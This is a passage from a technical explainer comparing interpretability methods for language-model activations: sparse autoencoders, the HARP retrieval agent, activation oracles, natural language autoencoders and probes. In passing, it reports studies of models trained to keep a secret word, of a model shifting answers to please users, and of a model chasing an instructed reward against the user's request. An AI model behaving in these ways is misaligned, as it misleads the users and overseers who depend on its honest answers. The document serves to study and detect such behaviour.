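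| 3 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | −0.87 | 0 |

The decoder rebuilds the state exactly, so the loss is 0. With $k$ = 1 it would return $3u_1$, and the loss would be 1.

The encoder's weights differ from the directions because the directions overlap. The inner products of the state with $u_1$ and $u_2$ are 3.5 and 2.5, which are both too high because each includes a contribution from the other concept. According to *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), training shapes the encoder's weights to reduce this interference. Some interference will usually remain when there are many more features than coordinates.

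A low loss doesn't guarantee useful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features and $k$ = 1 could rebuild every state perfectly, in effect by giving each its own feature, but those features wouldn't capture anything the states have in common.

In practice, rebuilding is far from perfect. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's states for 40 billion tokens. When they replaced GPT-4's states with the rebuilt ones, its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training computation. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Position* that a rebuilt state contains strictly less information than the original.

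Some features also stop firing during training. These "dead" features made up 7% of Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, but up to 90% in tests without measures to prevent them. In the largest of Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs, trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of 34 million features were dead. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links dead features to extreme values in some activation coordinates. Such values can also distort cosine similarity.

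### Querying an SAE by example

To query an SAE, an analyst runs a passage through the model, lists the features that fire on it, and reads other texts where each one fires. The website Neuronpedia demonstrates the first step with a sentence about Dickens's *Great Expectations*. When the user limits the search to the title, the top result is a feature that fires on the word "Great". The strongest feature can therefore be as uninformative as the nearest neighbour.

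Some features fire on so many tokens that they crowd out the rest. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes a filter that hides them, but it can also hide features for general concepts. To look for a feature that represents words starting with "z", Lin entered several such words and loosened the filter, because a general feature should fire more often than one for "zebra". The search found a feature that fired on all 427 z-words Lin then tested. Lin doesn't describe testing words that start with other letters, so the feature may also fire on some of those.

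Templeton and colleagues looked up the features that fired most strongly on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". One represented that bridge, another represented the word "bridge" in several languages, and a third represented landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square. Each feature has its own list of texts that activate it, so an analyst can explore the landmarks without bridges filling the results. A search with the whole state would mix these interpretations in one ranking.

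As with prototypes, the top matches can make a feature look narrower than it is. The strongest matches for the Golden Gate Bridge feature are essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker matches include similar bridges and other tourist attractions.

Several examples make the query less ambiguous. Templeton and colleagues often kept only the features that fired on every passage in one set and on no passage in a contrasting set. When they searched with a photo of the Golden Gate Bridge, they also used a photo of Taylor Swift to exclude features that fire on pictures in general.

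In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let the analyst choose which features to use. They represent each document by each feature's highest activation in it, then keep only the features whose labels relate to a property such as tone. This matched or beat other methods at retrieving texts by a chosen property. The method requires the analyst to name the property. An analyst could instead look through the features that activate on an example, and would then only need to recognise an interesting one.

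### What an SAE search can miss

The strongest features don't always affect the output most. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off features one at a time to see which contributed to the answer, "Sacramento". The features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California were among the five with the largest effects, but ranked only 70th and 97th by strength. An analyst who read only the ten strongest features would have missed both. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

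An SAE can also lack a feature for information the model can produce. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in their largest SAE. Rare concepts were the least likely to have their own features. The researchers estimate that isolating a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features. The rebuilt states may still contain such a concept as a combination of other features, but an analyst reading the features one by one would probably miss it.

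Other concepts don't fit a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the states for days of the week, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 lie along curves or curved surfaces. Moving states gradually from one day's position to the next also changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape affects its output. SAEs tend to divide such a curve among many features, each covering part of it. A query about Wednesday could therefore lead to a feature for a few midweek days, with no indication that it belongs to a larger pattern.

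### HARP's search loop

HARP's 26 million stored states come from about 3,900 documents, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, directs the search. The agent never sees the passage that produced the state it is studying. It works as follows:

1. It searches the store with the target state $a$ and reads the text around about ten matches.
2. It guesses a theme that the matches share.
3. It averages the states of the matches that fit the theme and scales the result to length 1, which gives a direction $u$. It can first subtract the average of states that don't fit.
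4. It projects $u$ out of the target:

$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u$$

5. It searches with the remainder, $a'$. If the theme has disappeared from the matches, it accepts the concept and looks for the next one. Otherwise it chooses better examples, or removes three to five directions together.

In Balasubramanian and Feizi's illustration, the agent first finds music in general, then narrower themes such as artists, charts and radio, and production credits. The concepts don't have to come from a fixed dictionary, and each has a direction that the analyst can test separately.

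Step 5 gives the agent a check that an ordinary neighbour search lacks, but concepts that fail the check can still reach the user. The instructions require the agent to return exactly as many concepts as the user requests, so if one still fails after both remedies, the agent has to accept the best attempt and move on.

The instructions also steer the agent towards familiar concepts by giving examples such as "Politics and Government", "Family Issues" and "Castles" and calling for explanations at that level. This probably helps in a test where the right answers are topics, but it makes the agent less likely to report a grammatical pattern or a theme without an ordinary name.

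### What projection leaves behind

When concepts overlap, removing one distorts the next. Take the state $a = 3u_1 + u_2$ from the SAE example, and suppose the agent has found $u_1$ exactly. The inner product of $a$ and $u_1$ is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the projection removes $3.5u_1$, although the state contains only $3u_1$:

$$a' = 3u_1 + u_2 - 3.5u_1 = u_2 - 0.5u_1$$

The remainder has length $\sqrt{0.75}$, or about 0.87, and points 30 degrees away from $u_2$. It contains a negative amount of the first concept, which means less than average because HARP subtracts the corpus mean from every state. The next search will therefore favour texts that have the second concept and unusually little of the first. If the agent averages those matches, its direction for the second concept may also contain a negative amount of the first.

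The more two concepts overlap, the less of the second remains after the first is removed. If the inner product of $u_1$ and $u_2$ were 0.95, the remainder would have a length of only 0.31, so small errors in $u_1$ or unrelated parts of the state could easily outweigh it. HARP should therefore work least well on closely related concepts.

The agent has only an average of matching states, which may contain more than one concept. If most of the matches about music are also song lyrics, their average will point partly towards lyrics. Projecting out that average will then remove some of both music and lyrics, and the agent may never report lyrics as a separate concept.

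Removing concepts one at a time can also bring earlier ones back. Suppose the agent finds $u_2$ exactly in the second search and projects it out of the remainder. This leaves $0.25u_2 - 0.5u_1$, which is no longer at right angles to $u_1$, so the first concept would interfere again in a third search. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE that uses this procedure, called matching pursuit. At each step it picks the feature that best matches the remainder and subtracts that feature's contribution, so the new remainder is exactly at right angles only to that feature. A variant called orthogonal matching pursuit corrects for all the earlier choices. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that the simpler procedure often gave nearly the same result on real states.

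HARP avoids this problem by refitting all the accepted directions together to the original state each time. In the example, this gives the correct amounts, $3u_1$ and $1u_2$, with nothing left over. But the agent must first find $u_2$ from the distorted remainder.

### The activation oracle as a rival

Balasubramanian and Feizi compared HARP with an SAE and with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by training a copy of the model under study. An analyst writes a question preceded by a placeholder token. At an early layer, the oracle's state at the placeholder, $h$, is combined with the state under study, $v$:

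$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

This scales $v$ to the length of $h$ before adding it. The oracle then answers in ordinary language.

Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle on about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about texts, and tasks that required predicting the words before or after a given state. An oracle is easy to use, but it doesn't show how it reached an answer. It also often guesses wrong without expressing doubt, because it wasn't trained to indicate uncertainty.

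### Finding the main concepts in a passage

The first comparison used 200 summaries of US congressional bills and 200 short Wikipedia passages. For each text, Balasubramanian and Feizi averaged the states of all its tokens in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and took five concepts from each method. GPT-5 mini judged how much of the text the five concepts covered and how important each one was, first against the text itself and then against concepts people had listed.

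HARP scored highest on both measures for both sets of texts, and its coverage was roughly 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the other methods. The oracle produced the most near-duplicates, which made up 24% of its later suggestions for bills and 31% for Wikipedia, compared with less than about 10% for HARP and the SAE. HARP's low rate is consistent with the purpose of its projection step, which is to stop the agent from finding the same theme again. But the researchers give no score for HARP without that step, and they told both HARP and the oracle to avoid duplicates.

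The SAE may have done worse partly because the language model interpreting it saw only short feature labels written by another model, while HARP's agent read the retrieved texts. Balasubramanian and Feizi describe these labels as often generic, and the judge was instructed to give little credit to generic answers such as "legal language". An agent that read the texts behind each feature might have done better with the same SAE.

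The test on bills was also unequal, because Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal documents to HARP's store but gave the SAE and the oracle no extra data. They present this flexibility as an advantage of retrieval, and it is, but they knew which documents to add because they knew the passages were bills. An analyst studying a state of unknown meaning would first have to notice that none of the matches fit and then guess what was missing.

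### Detecting concepts and hidden information

The other tests had definite right answers. In the table of results, AUC is another name for AUROC.

| Test | HARP | SAE | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept (AUC) | 0.892 | 0.704 | 0.877 |
| The same, against closely related texts only (AUC) | 0.856 | 0.693 | 0.756 |
| Finding a hidden word | 73% | 51% | 80% |
| Finding the user's assumed gender | 94% | 72% | 91% |

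The detection test covered only ten concepts, such as references to JSON, a data format. HARP led the oracle by just 0.015 when the comparison included unrelated texts. Its lead was much larger for closely related texts, such as code that handles data without mentioning JSON, but there were only 48 of these across all ten concepts. Balasubramanian and Feizi omit error bars, saying they are much smaller than the effects, but that is hard to assess for a difference of 0.015.

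In this test, the agent wrote 25 pairs of sentences that differed only in the concept, recorded their states and subtracted the average state of one set from that of the other. This is a simple probe trained on examples that a language model wrote. HARP did not search its store, so the success is evidence for probes rather than for retrieval. The gender test used the same method.

The researchers also tested steering, which means adding a concept's direction to the model's states while it generates text. A judge rated the text from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency, and a zero on any of these made the overall score zero. HARP's directions scored 0.20, which is still low, and the SAE's scored 0.02. Weak steering often failed to produce the concept, and strong steering made the text incoherent.

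The hidden-word test used 20 versions of Gemma that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. HARP searched once with the state at a token where the model begins its reply, and the agent guessed the word from the ten closest texts. The oracle won this test by seven percentage points, although the paper's abstract claims that HARP outperforms both rivals on "secret elicitation". HARP won the gender test, which used two models trained to assume that the user was male or female. The oracle's average over the two tests was still slightly higher, at 85.5% to HARP's 83.5%.

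These scores also depend heavily on how the methods are tested. Karvonen and colleagues reported 21% for their oracle on the same family of secret-keeping models, compared with 80% here. They gave it the states from the whole prompt, though they found that a single token could work better. Balasubramanian and Feizi used a single token and also accepted related guesses, such as "music" for "song", if a language model judged them close enough. Their scores therefore measure how often a method found the right theme, which is easier than finding the exact word.

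### Are trained methods "lossy databases"?

Balasubramanian and Feizi use these results to argue that an SAE or an oracle is a "lossy database". Training compresses a large collection of states and texts into a dictionary or a language model, and a concept that the collection covers poorly stays missing until retraining. HARP keeps the states and texts themselves, so it can be extended just by adding documents. The best evidence for this view is the hidden-word test, in which one search recovered most of the oracle's performance. HARP's store was also small compared with the roughly one billion states used to train the SAE.

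But HARP's store is incomplete too, because it holds far fewer documents, although it loses nothing from the ones it holds. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would occur about 26 times in the store, which may be enough for a search. One that appears once in a billion tokens would probably not occur at all.

The tests also can't show whether any method goes beyond its data. A method could find the main topics of a bill by roughly reconstructing its text from the state and summarising that, a problem *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports three tests in which text inversion can't help, such as predicting the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model has written any of it. Released oracles scored at or near chance on all three. Retrieval depends on nearby text even more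 directly, so HARP might well fail them too. The hidden-word test also avoids the problem, because the word isn't in the prompt, and the oracle did better than HARP on that test.

Balasubramanian and Feizi describe their results as a lower bound on what retrieval can do, not an upper bound on trained methods, and call for tests that require insights beyond the training data.

They also acknowledge that HARP's tools are almost entirely linear. HARP can average states, subtract them and remove directions, but it can't isolate a concept that the model represents only as a combination of others or computes over several layers. Removing several directions at once could handle concepts arranged on a simple curve, such as weekdays in a circle, but the agent would still have to recognise from the matching texts that the days belong together.

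## Naming a retrieved group and testing the name

A search, a clustering or a sparse autoencoder produces a group of inputs that the analyst still has to name. Plausible names are easy to find because any ten texts share many properties. A name is a claim about the network only if the analyst can derive predictions from it that could fail, such as which other inputs belong to the group and how the output will change if someone alters the network's states.

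### Two names for ten neighbours

Suppose a sentence from a lease returns ten neighbours. All ten come from contracts or statutes and have more than 30 words, so "legal text" and "long sentences" both fit every neighbour. Reading ten more probably wouldn't help to choose between the two names, because most legal sentences in the corpus are long.

The next step is to predict which new sentences belong to the group. The analyst sets a similarity threshold, for example the score of the tenth neighbour, and counts any sentence above it as a member. Suppose that the states in fact reflect length, so that every long sentence is a member and no short one is. The analyst tests "legal text" on 12 legal sentences, 11 of them long, and 12 random sentences from other sources, 2 of them long. The name correctly predicts 11 members, wrongly includes 1 sentence and misses 2. The F1 score combines these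 counts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{2 \times \text{correct} + \text{wrongly included} + \text{missed}} = \frac{22}{22 + 1 + 2} = 0.88$$

An analyst who had thought only of "legal text" might well stop there. But if the 12 other sentences are all long ones about cooking, "legal text" misses all 12, and its score falls to 22/35, or 0.63. "Long sentences" scores 1 in both tests. The difficulty of a held-out test therefore depends on which non-members it includes.

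An analyst can distinguish between the names by testing two sentences, each of which fits only one name. One is a short legal sentence, "The tenant shall pay the rent monthly." The other is a 40-word description of a walk along the coast.

| Short legal sentence | Long sentence about a walk | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| member | not a member | legal text |
| not a member | member | long sentences |
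| member | member | either property is enough, or the sentences share a third one |
| not a member | not a member | the group needs both properties, or a third one |

The analyst should repeat the test with several such pairs, because each sentence also has properties other than the one being tested. The tenant sentence, for example, might belong to the group only because it contains "shall". The analyst can test this with a legal sentence that lacks the word and an everyday sentence that contains it.

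### Automated descriptions and their scores

People can't write and test a description for every feature of a large SAE. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents software that uses language models to do both. Typically, one model reads the texts on which a feature fires most strongly and writes a description. Another model uses only that description to predict which new texts will make the feature fire, and the accuracy of its predictions is the description's score. The score depends on the choice of texts, as in the lease example, but not on how convincing the description sounds.

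Newer systems also revise their descriptions. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, present InterpAgent, in which a language model runs the following loop:

1. It proposes a description, or takes one from another source.
2. It writes 12 texts that should make the feature fire and 12 similar texts that shouldn't.
3. It runs all 24 through the model under study and records the feature's strength on each.
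4. It scores the description on seven measures. Some test predictions, one is a language model's opinion of how coherent the description is, and others measure the gap between the two sets of strengths.
5. It looks at the weakest scores, writes new descriptions and repeats the test.

One measure of the gap is Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each set. If the feature's strength averages 4 on the first 12 texts and 1 on the others, with a spread of 1.5, then $d$ is 2.

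Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared an initial description of each feature with descriptions from up to four rounds of revision. They ranked the descriptions on each measure and averaged the ranks.

| Language model writing the descriptions | Features | A revised description ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

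These figures are weaker evidence for revision than they seem. If the initial description and the four revised ones were all equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance. The agent also writes new test texts for each description, so some descriptions may be tested on easier texts than others.

Individual cases are more convincing. The first description of one feature was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions added that the texts were in informal French. For another feature, the descriptions never converged. "Coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" had nearly the same average rank, and the agent reported that the feature had several meanings.

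InterpAgent can also look for features to describe. It groups prompts with similar activations, then tests which features are stronger in one group than in the others. A language model screens the candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them. The features it kept for five language families, code, mathematics and harmful content were all significantly stronger on matching prompts than on random ones. This is unsurprising because the system had selected the features for a similar difference. The user also has to ask for a language or topic, so these results don't show that the system can find an unanticipated concept.

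### Testing whether the model uses the property

A name can predict membership perfectly even if the model never uses the property, just as a probe can read information that later layers don't use. To test whether the model uses the property, an analyst can steer the model with a direction, or remove that direction, and see whether the output changes as expected from the name. InterpAgent has an optional steering test like this but doesn't normally use it to rank descriptions.

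The steering direction should isolate the property in the name. Suppose that, relative to the corpus average, legal content moves a state by (1, 0) and length moves it by (0, 1). The ten neighbours are both long and legal, so their average is (1, 1). Steering with that average would make the model's sentences longer and their wording more legal, which would fit either name. Subtracting the average state of short everyday sentences from the average state of short legal sentences gives (1, 0). If steering with this direction produces legal wording without longer sentences, the model can use legal content separately from length.

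To test removal, the analyst projects the direction out of the model's states and checks whether this harms its continuations of contracts more than its continuations of other texts. Both tests need a comparison with random directions of the same size, because any large enough change will disrupt the output.

A failed test doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the property. The change may be too weak or at the wrong layer, or other tokens may carry the same information. Some features also steer the model better than others. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will change the model's behaviour.

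### Asking an activation oracle

Another approach skips the group and translates a single state directly into words. *LatentQA* introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about a model's states, and trained a language model for it on automatically generated questions and answers. Activation oracles, which Balasubramanian and Feizi compared with HARP, are a later version.

Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested released oracles for the Qwen 3 models on tasks unlike those in the oracles' training. In one test, 49.4% of answers about problems in subjects such as geometry, physics and logic were vague or generic. Vague answers are hard to prove wrong, and more specific answers were sometimes made up. For example, when the model was working on a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle produced text about the letters in "BANANA".

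The clearest test worked like the pair of sentences above, but kept the words the same and changed the state. The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one missing a necessary fact. They found 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions. An oracle that could read the state should have told the versions apart, but the one tested gave both the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. It also reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

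The other tests had similar results:

- When the oracle had to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, "10" and "12" came up for every problem, whether the answer was 138 or −8369.
- When the model was about to change its line of reasoning, about 10% of the oracle's explanations were correct and specific. About 5% remained after the researchers excluded cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text.
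- The oracle had an AUROC of 0.60 at detecting answers that the model had changed to please the user. A probe scored 0.77, but on its own training data, which probably flatters it.

An oracle's answer can also come from what it learned in training. Qwen 3 has learned about political topics that it refuses to discuss, and the oracle is a retrained copy of Qwen 3. On some of these topics, the oracle revealed more when the researchers gave it no internal states. A correct answer alone therefore doesn't show that the oracle read it from the state.

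The oracle did better on other tests. When the researchers steered the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected this before the change was visible in the text. It also chose the right explanation from four options in 66% of 15 questions, compared with 47% for a language model given only the text. This suggests that an oracle is more useful for choosing between names than for proposing one, though 15 questions is a very small sample. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes versions that are easier to use but only marginally more capable.

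### Translating without a question

A question can give away the answer that the analyst expects. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of a model together. The verbaliser turns a state $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the state from that text alone. Nobody knows in advance what a state contains, so, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, a good description is one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. If the rebuilt state is $\hat{h}$ and the average state is $\bar{h}$, the score is

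$$\text{fraction of variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

For example, if the average squared error is 0.15 and the average squared distance from the mean is 0.5, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the text to be readable, and some early versines produced garbled text that still rebuilt states well. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by another language model and penalised it for drifting too far from ordinary language. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they seem to depend mainly on what the words mean. But training first on summaries may favour concepts that a summary would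 mention.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. The verbaliser's descriptions contained many false claims about the model's input text, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same as the reconstructions improved. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description included a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy for identifying individual false claims.

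These checks cover only claims that anyone can verify by reading the text, so claims about what the model is planning or assuming need other evidence. For example, when a model was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, and changed the rhyme and the food to match. They then converted both versions of the description back into model states and steered the model with the difference between them. The steering succeeded only about half the time, but when it did, the couplet usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

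That edit contained the word "mouse", so it may just have made the word more likely. In a better test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without adding anything about odd numbers, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random direction had a smaller effect.

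They also investigated why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on text translation tools, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard (Lindsey, 2026). *Interpretability team priorities update* explains that the team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

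### Two right answers for the same data

Even a perfectly tested group may not be the only correct way to divide the states. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example with two observable states, $u$ and $v$, that are equally common. Two models of the hidden concepts behind them fit equally well:

| | Noisy link | Exact link |
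|---|---|---|
| Concepts | $a$ (3/4 of inputs), $b$ (1/4) | $c$ (1/2), $d$ (1/2) |
| States they produce | $a$ gives $u$ 2/3 of the time and $v$ 1/3; $b$ always gives $v$ | $c$ always gives $u$; $d$ always gives $v$ |
| Share of $u$ | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share of $v$ | 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Concept behind $u$ | $a$ | $c$ |
| Concept behind $v$ | $a$ or $b$, equally likely | $d$ |

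Out of 100 inputs, the noisy model assigns 75 to its larger concept, and the exact model assigns 50 to each of its two concepts. Every state an analyst could observe is the same in both models, but $v$ means something different in each. In the noisy model, half of the inputs with state $v$ belong to the same concept as all the inputs with state $u$, while in the exact model none do.

Collecting more states wouldn't help, because both models predict the same proportions. An analyst would need labels for some inputs with state $v$, or an assumption about the link between concepts and states. Squires and Ravikumar prove that this kind of ambiguity disappears if every model under consideration converts concepts one-to-one into some intermediate form and then adds noise in the same way. Their two models break this condition because only one of them has a noisy link. An analyst who assumes that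 the link is exact would choose $c$ and $d$, but couldn't confirm that assumption from the states alone.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

SAEs have a similar problem in practice. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings can learn substantially different features if their random starting points differ. A feature might therefore have an accurate description but not appear in an SAE trained from a different starting point.

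The features an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of circles, squares and triangles that can each be red, green or blue. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE could learn all nine combinations and use only one. Because training favours using fewer features, the larger SAE may replace "blue" and "square" with "blue square", though both dictionaries describe the shapes correctly.

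Leask and colleagues inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones to find out what the larger ones add. Some features improved the rebuilt states, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others made the rebuilt states worse because they duplicated features already there. The researchers also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It divided a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that SAEs don't find a complete set of indivisible concepts, and recommend choosing a size that suits the task.

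Two studies from October 2026 report more encouraging results. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute some of the inconsistency to the encoder, which estimates all the strengths in a single step. In a test with artificial states made from 3,072 known directions, the strengths from a standard SAE had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Optimising the strengths separately for each state, with the same dictionary, raised this to 0.98.

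Their method, ConSDL, therefore has no encoder. For each state $x$, it searches for the strengths $a$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Wa - b\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j a_j, \qquad a_j \ge 0$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the feature directions and constant vector, as in an SAE, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using features. It then recalculates the strengths of the chosen features without the penalty, which makes them too small, and uses the result to update the dictionary. On real vision and language models, the dictionaries from different runs were 17.6% more consistent than the average for six kinds of SAE, and the strengths were 35.9% more consistent.

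Choi and colleagues also found that, with artificial states, methods whose runs agreed more tended to recover the true directions better. Consistency is therefore a useful sign, but they built the artificial states by adding up a few directions, as the method assumes. If a real model represents something as a curve, as Bhalla and colleagues found for days of the week, every run could divide the curve in the same misleading way.

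In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a single correct dictionary exists and that SAEs of different sizes find different parts of it. They assume that every state is exactly a sum of at most $K$ features from a fixed set, that the features' directions are sufficiently distinct, and that the inputs contain enough different combinations of features. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe every state with fewer than $K$ features. A smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$ features for some states.

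In their example, a person sees a tree beside a pavement every day. A single word for the pair would save space, but describing a tree on its own would then take two words, one for the pair and one for "without a pavement". Separate words are more efficient once trees appear both with and without pavements. The theory predicts that larger SAEs should keep the most common features and add rarer ones.

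Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with up to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, while PCA mostly shared 0% and never more than 15%. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs but returned in larger ones, so Leask and colleagues' composite features might be a temporary stage as SAEs get larger. But the two studies used different kinds of model, and Peng and colleagues' results depend on choosing a suitable number of active features.

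If the theory is right, common concepts should be the most stable, and a rare concept found in one SAE will probably be missing from others. Its absence from a second SAE is therefore only weak evidence that it is an artifact of the first.

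## How labelled and unlabelled methods compare on known concepts

After naming a concept, an analyst still needs a way to detect it in new texts or pictures and to steer the model to express it. A probe has to learn the concept from labelled examples. An SAE or a clustering may already have a matching feature or cluster, but someone still has to pick it out, and most comparisons use labels to do that.

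### SAE features as inputs to a probe

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's state at the last token of each text and trained classifiers on SAE features as follows:

1. Convert each state into feature strengths.
2. Find each feature's average strength on the "yes" examples and on the "no" examples.
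3. Keep the 16 or 128 features whose two averages differ most.
4. Train a logistic regression on the strengths of those features.

They compared these with five kinds of classifier trained on the original states. One classifier took a vote among the labelled examples with the nearest states, which makes it the most similar of the five to a search by example. Ordinary logistic regression was most often the best.

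An analyst would normally try several methods and keep whichever does best on validation data (labelled examples held back from training). Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would raise the final test score. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the analyst would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Extra options can lower a score because one of them may do well on the validation data by luck. But SAE probes also did worse than the other methods when the researchers compared them directly.

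The researchers had expected SAEs to help most when data were poor. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half the labels. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results on average in any of these conditions. They also often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was 0.64 on French translations because it didn't fire on the French phrase.

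Bricken and colleagues had reported a small advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes did better than last-token probes in 19.6% of comparisons, up from 2.2%. But only the SAE probes had access to the whole text. When the non-SAE methods could also use a probe that learns which tokens to weigh most, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

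The most favourable case for SAEs involved wrong labels. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard dataset labelled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the dataset's labels. On those sentences, the feature matched the vote more often than logistic regression did, probably because a classifier trained on wrong labels learns some of the mistakes. The two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have done worse where the labels were right. The researchers could also find the mislabelled sentences by checking where logistic regression differed from the labels.

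### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote most of the examples, and each concept had 144 for training. The detection test included difficult negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For steering, another language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on each of the three criteria used in HARP's steering test, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the ratings.

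The table gives averages over both models, with ranks in brackets. Difference in means is the simple probe that HARP's agent used for detection. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains one direction for both detection and steering. Fine-tuning trains the model further to change its behaviour, and LoReFT and LoRA are versions that train fewer parameters.

| Method | What it uses for a concept | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
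|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | labelled examples | 0.942 (1) | 0.239 (6) |
| Linear probe | labelled examples | 0.940 (2) | 0.098 (11) |
| ReFT-r1 | labelled examples | 0.938 (3) | 0.543 (5) |
| Prompting | the concept's description | 0.929 (4) | 0.894 (1) |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | labelled examples | 0.917 (5) | 0.157 (8) |
| Word counts | labelled examples | 0.914 (6) | not tested |
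| Supervised steering vector | labelled examples | 0.912 (7) | 0.026 (12) |
| LAT, main direction of differences between random pairs | examples, labels unused | 0.712 (8) | 0.127 (9) |
| SAE feature chosen by description | the concept's description | 0.695 (9) | 0.165 (7) |
| PCA, main direction of variation | positive examples | 0.652 (10) | 0.105 (10) |
| LoReFT | positive examples | not tested | 0.741 (2) |
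| Full fine-tuning, smaller model only | positive examples | not tested | 0.676 (3) |
| LoRA | positive examples | not tested | 0.615 (4) |

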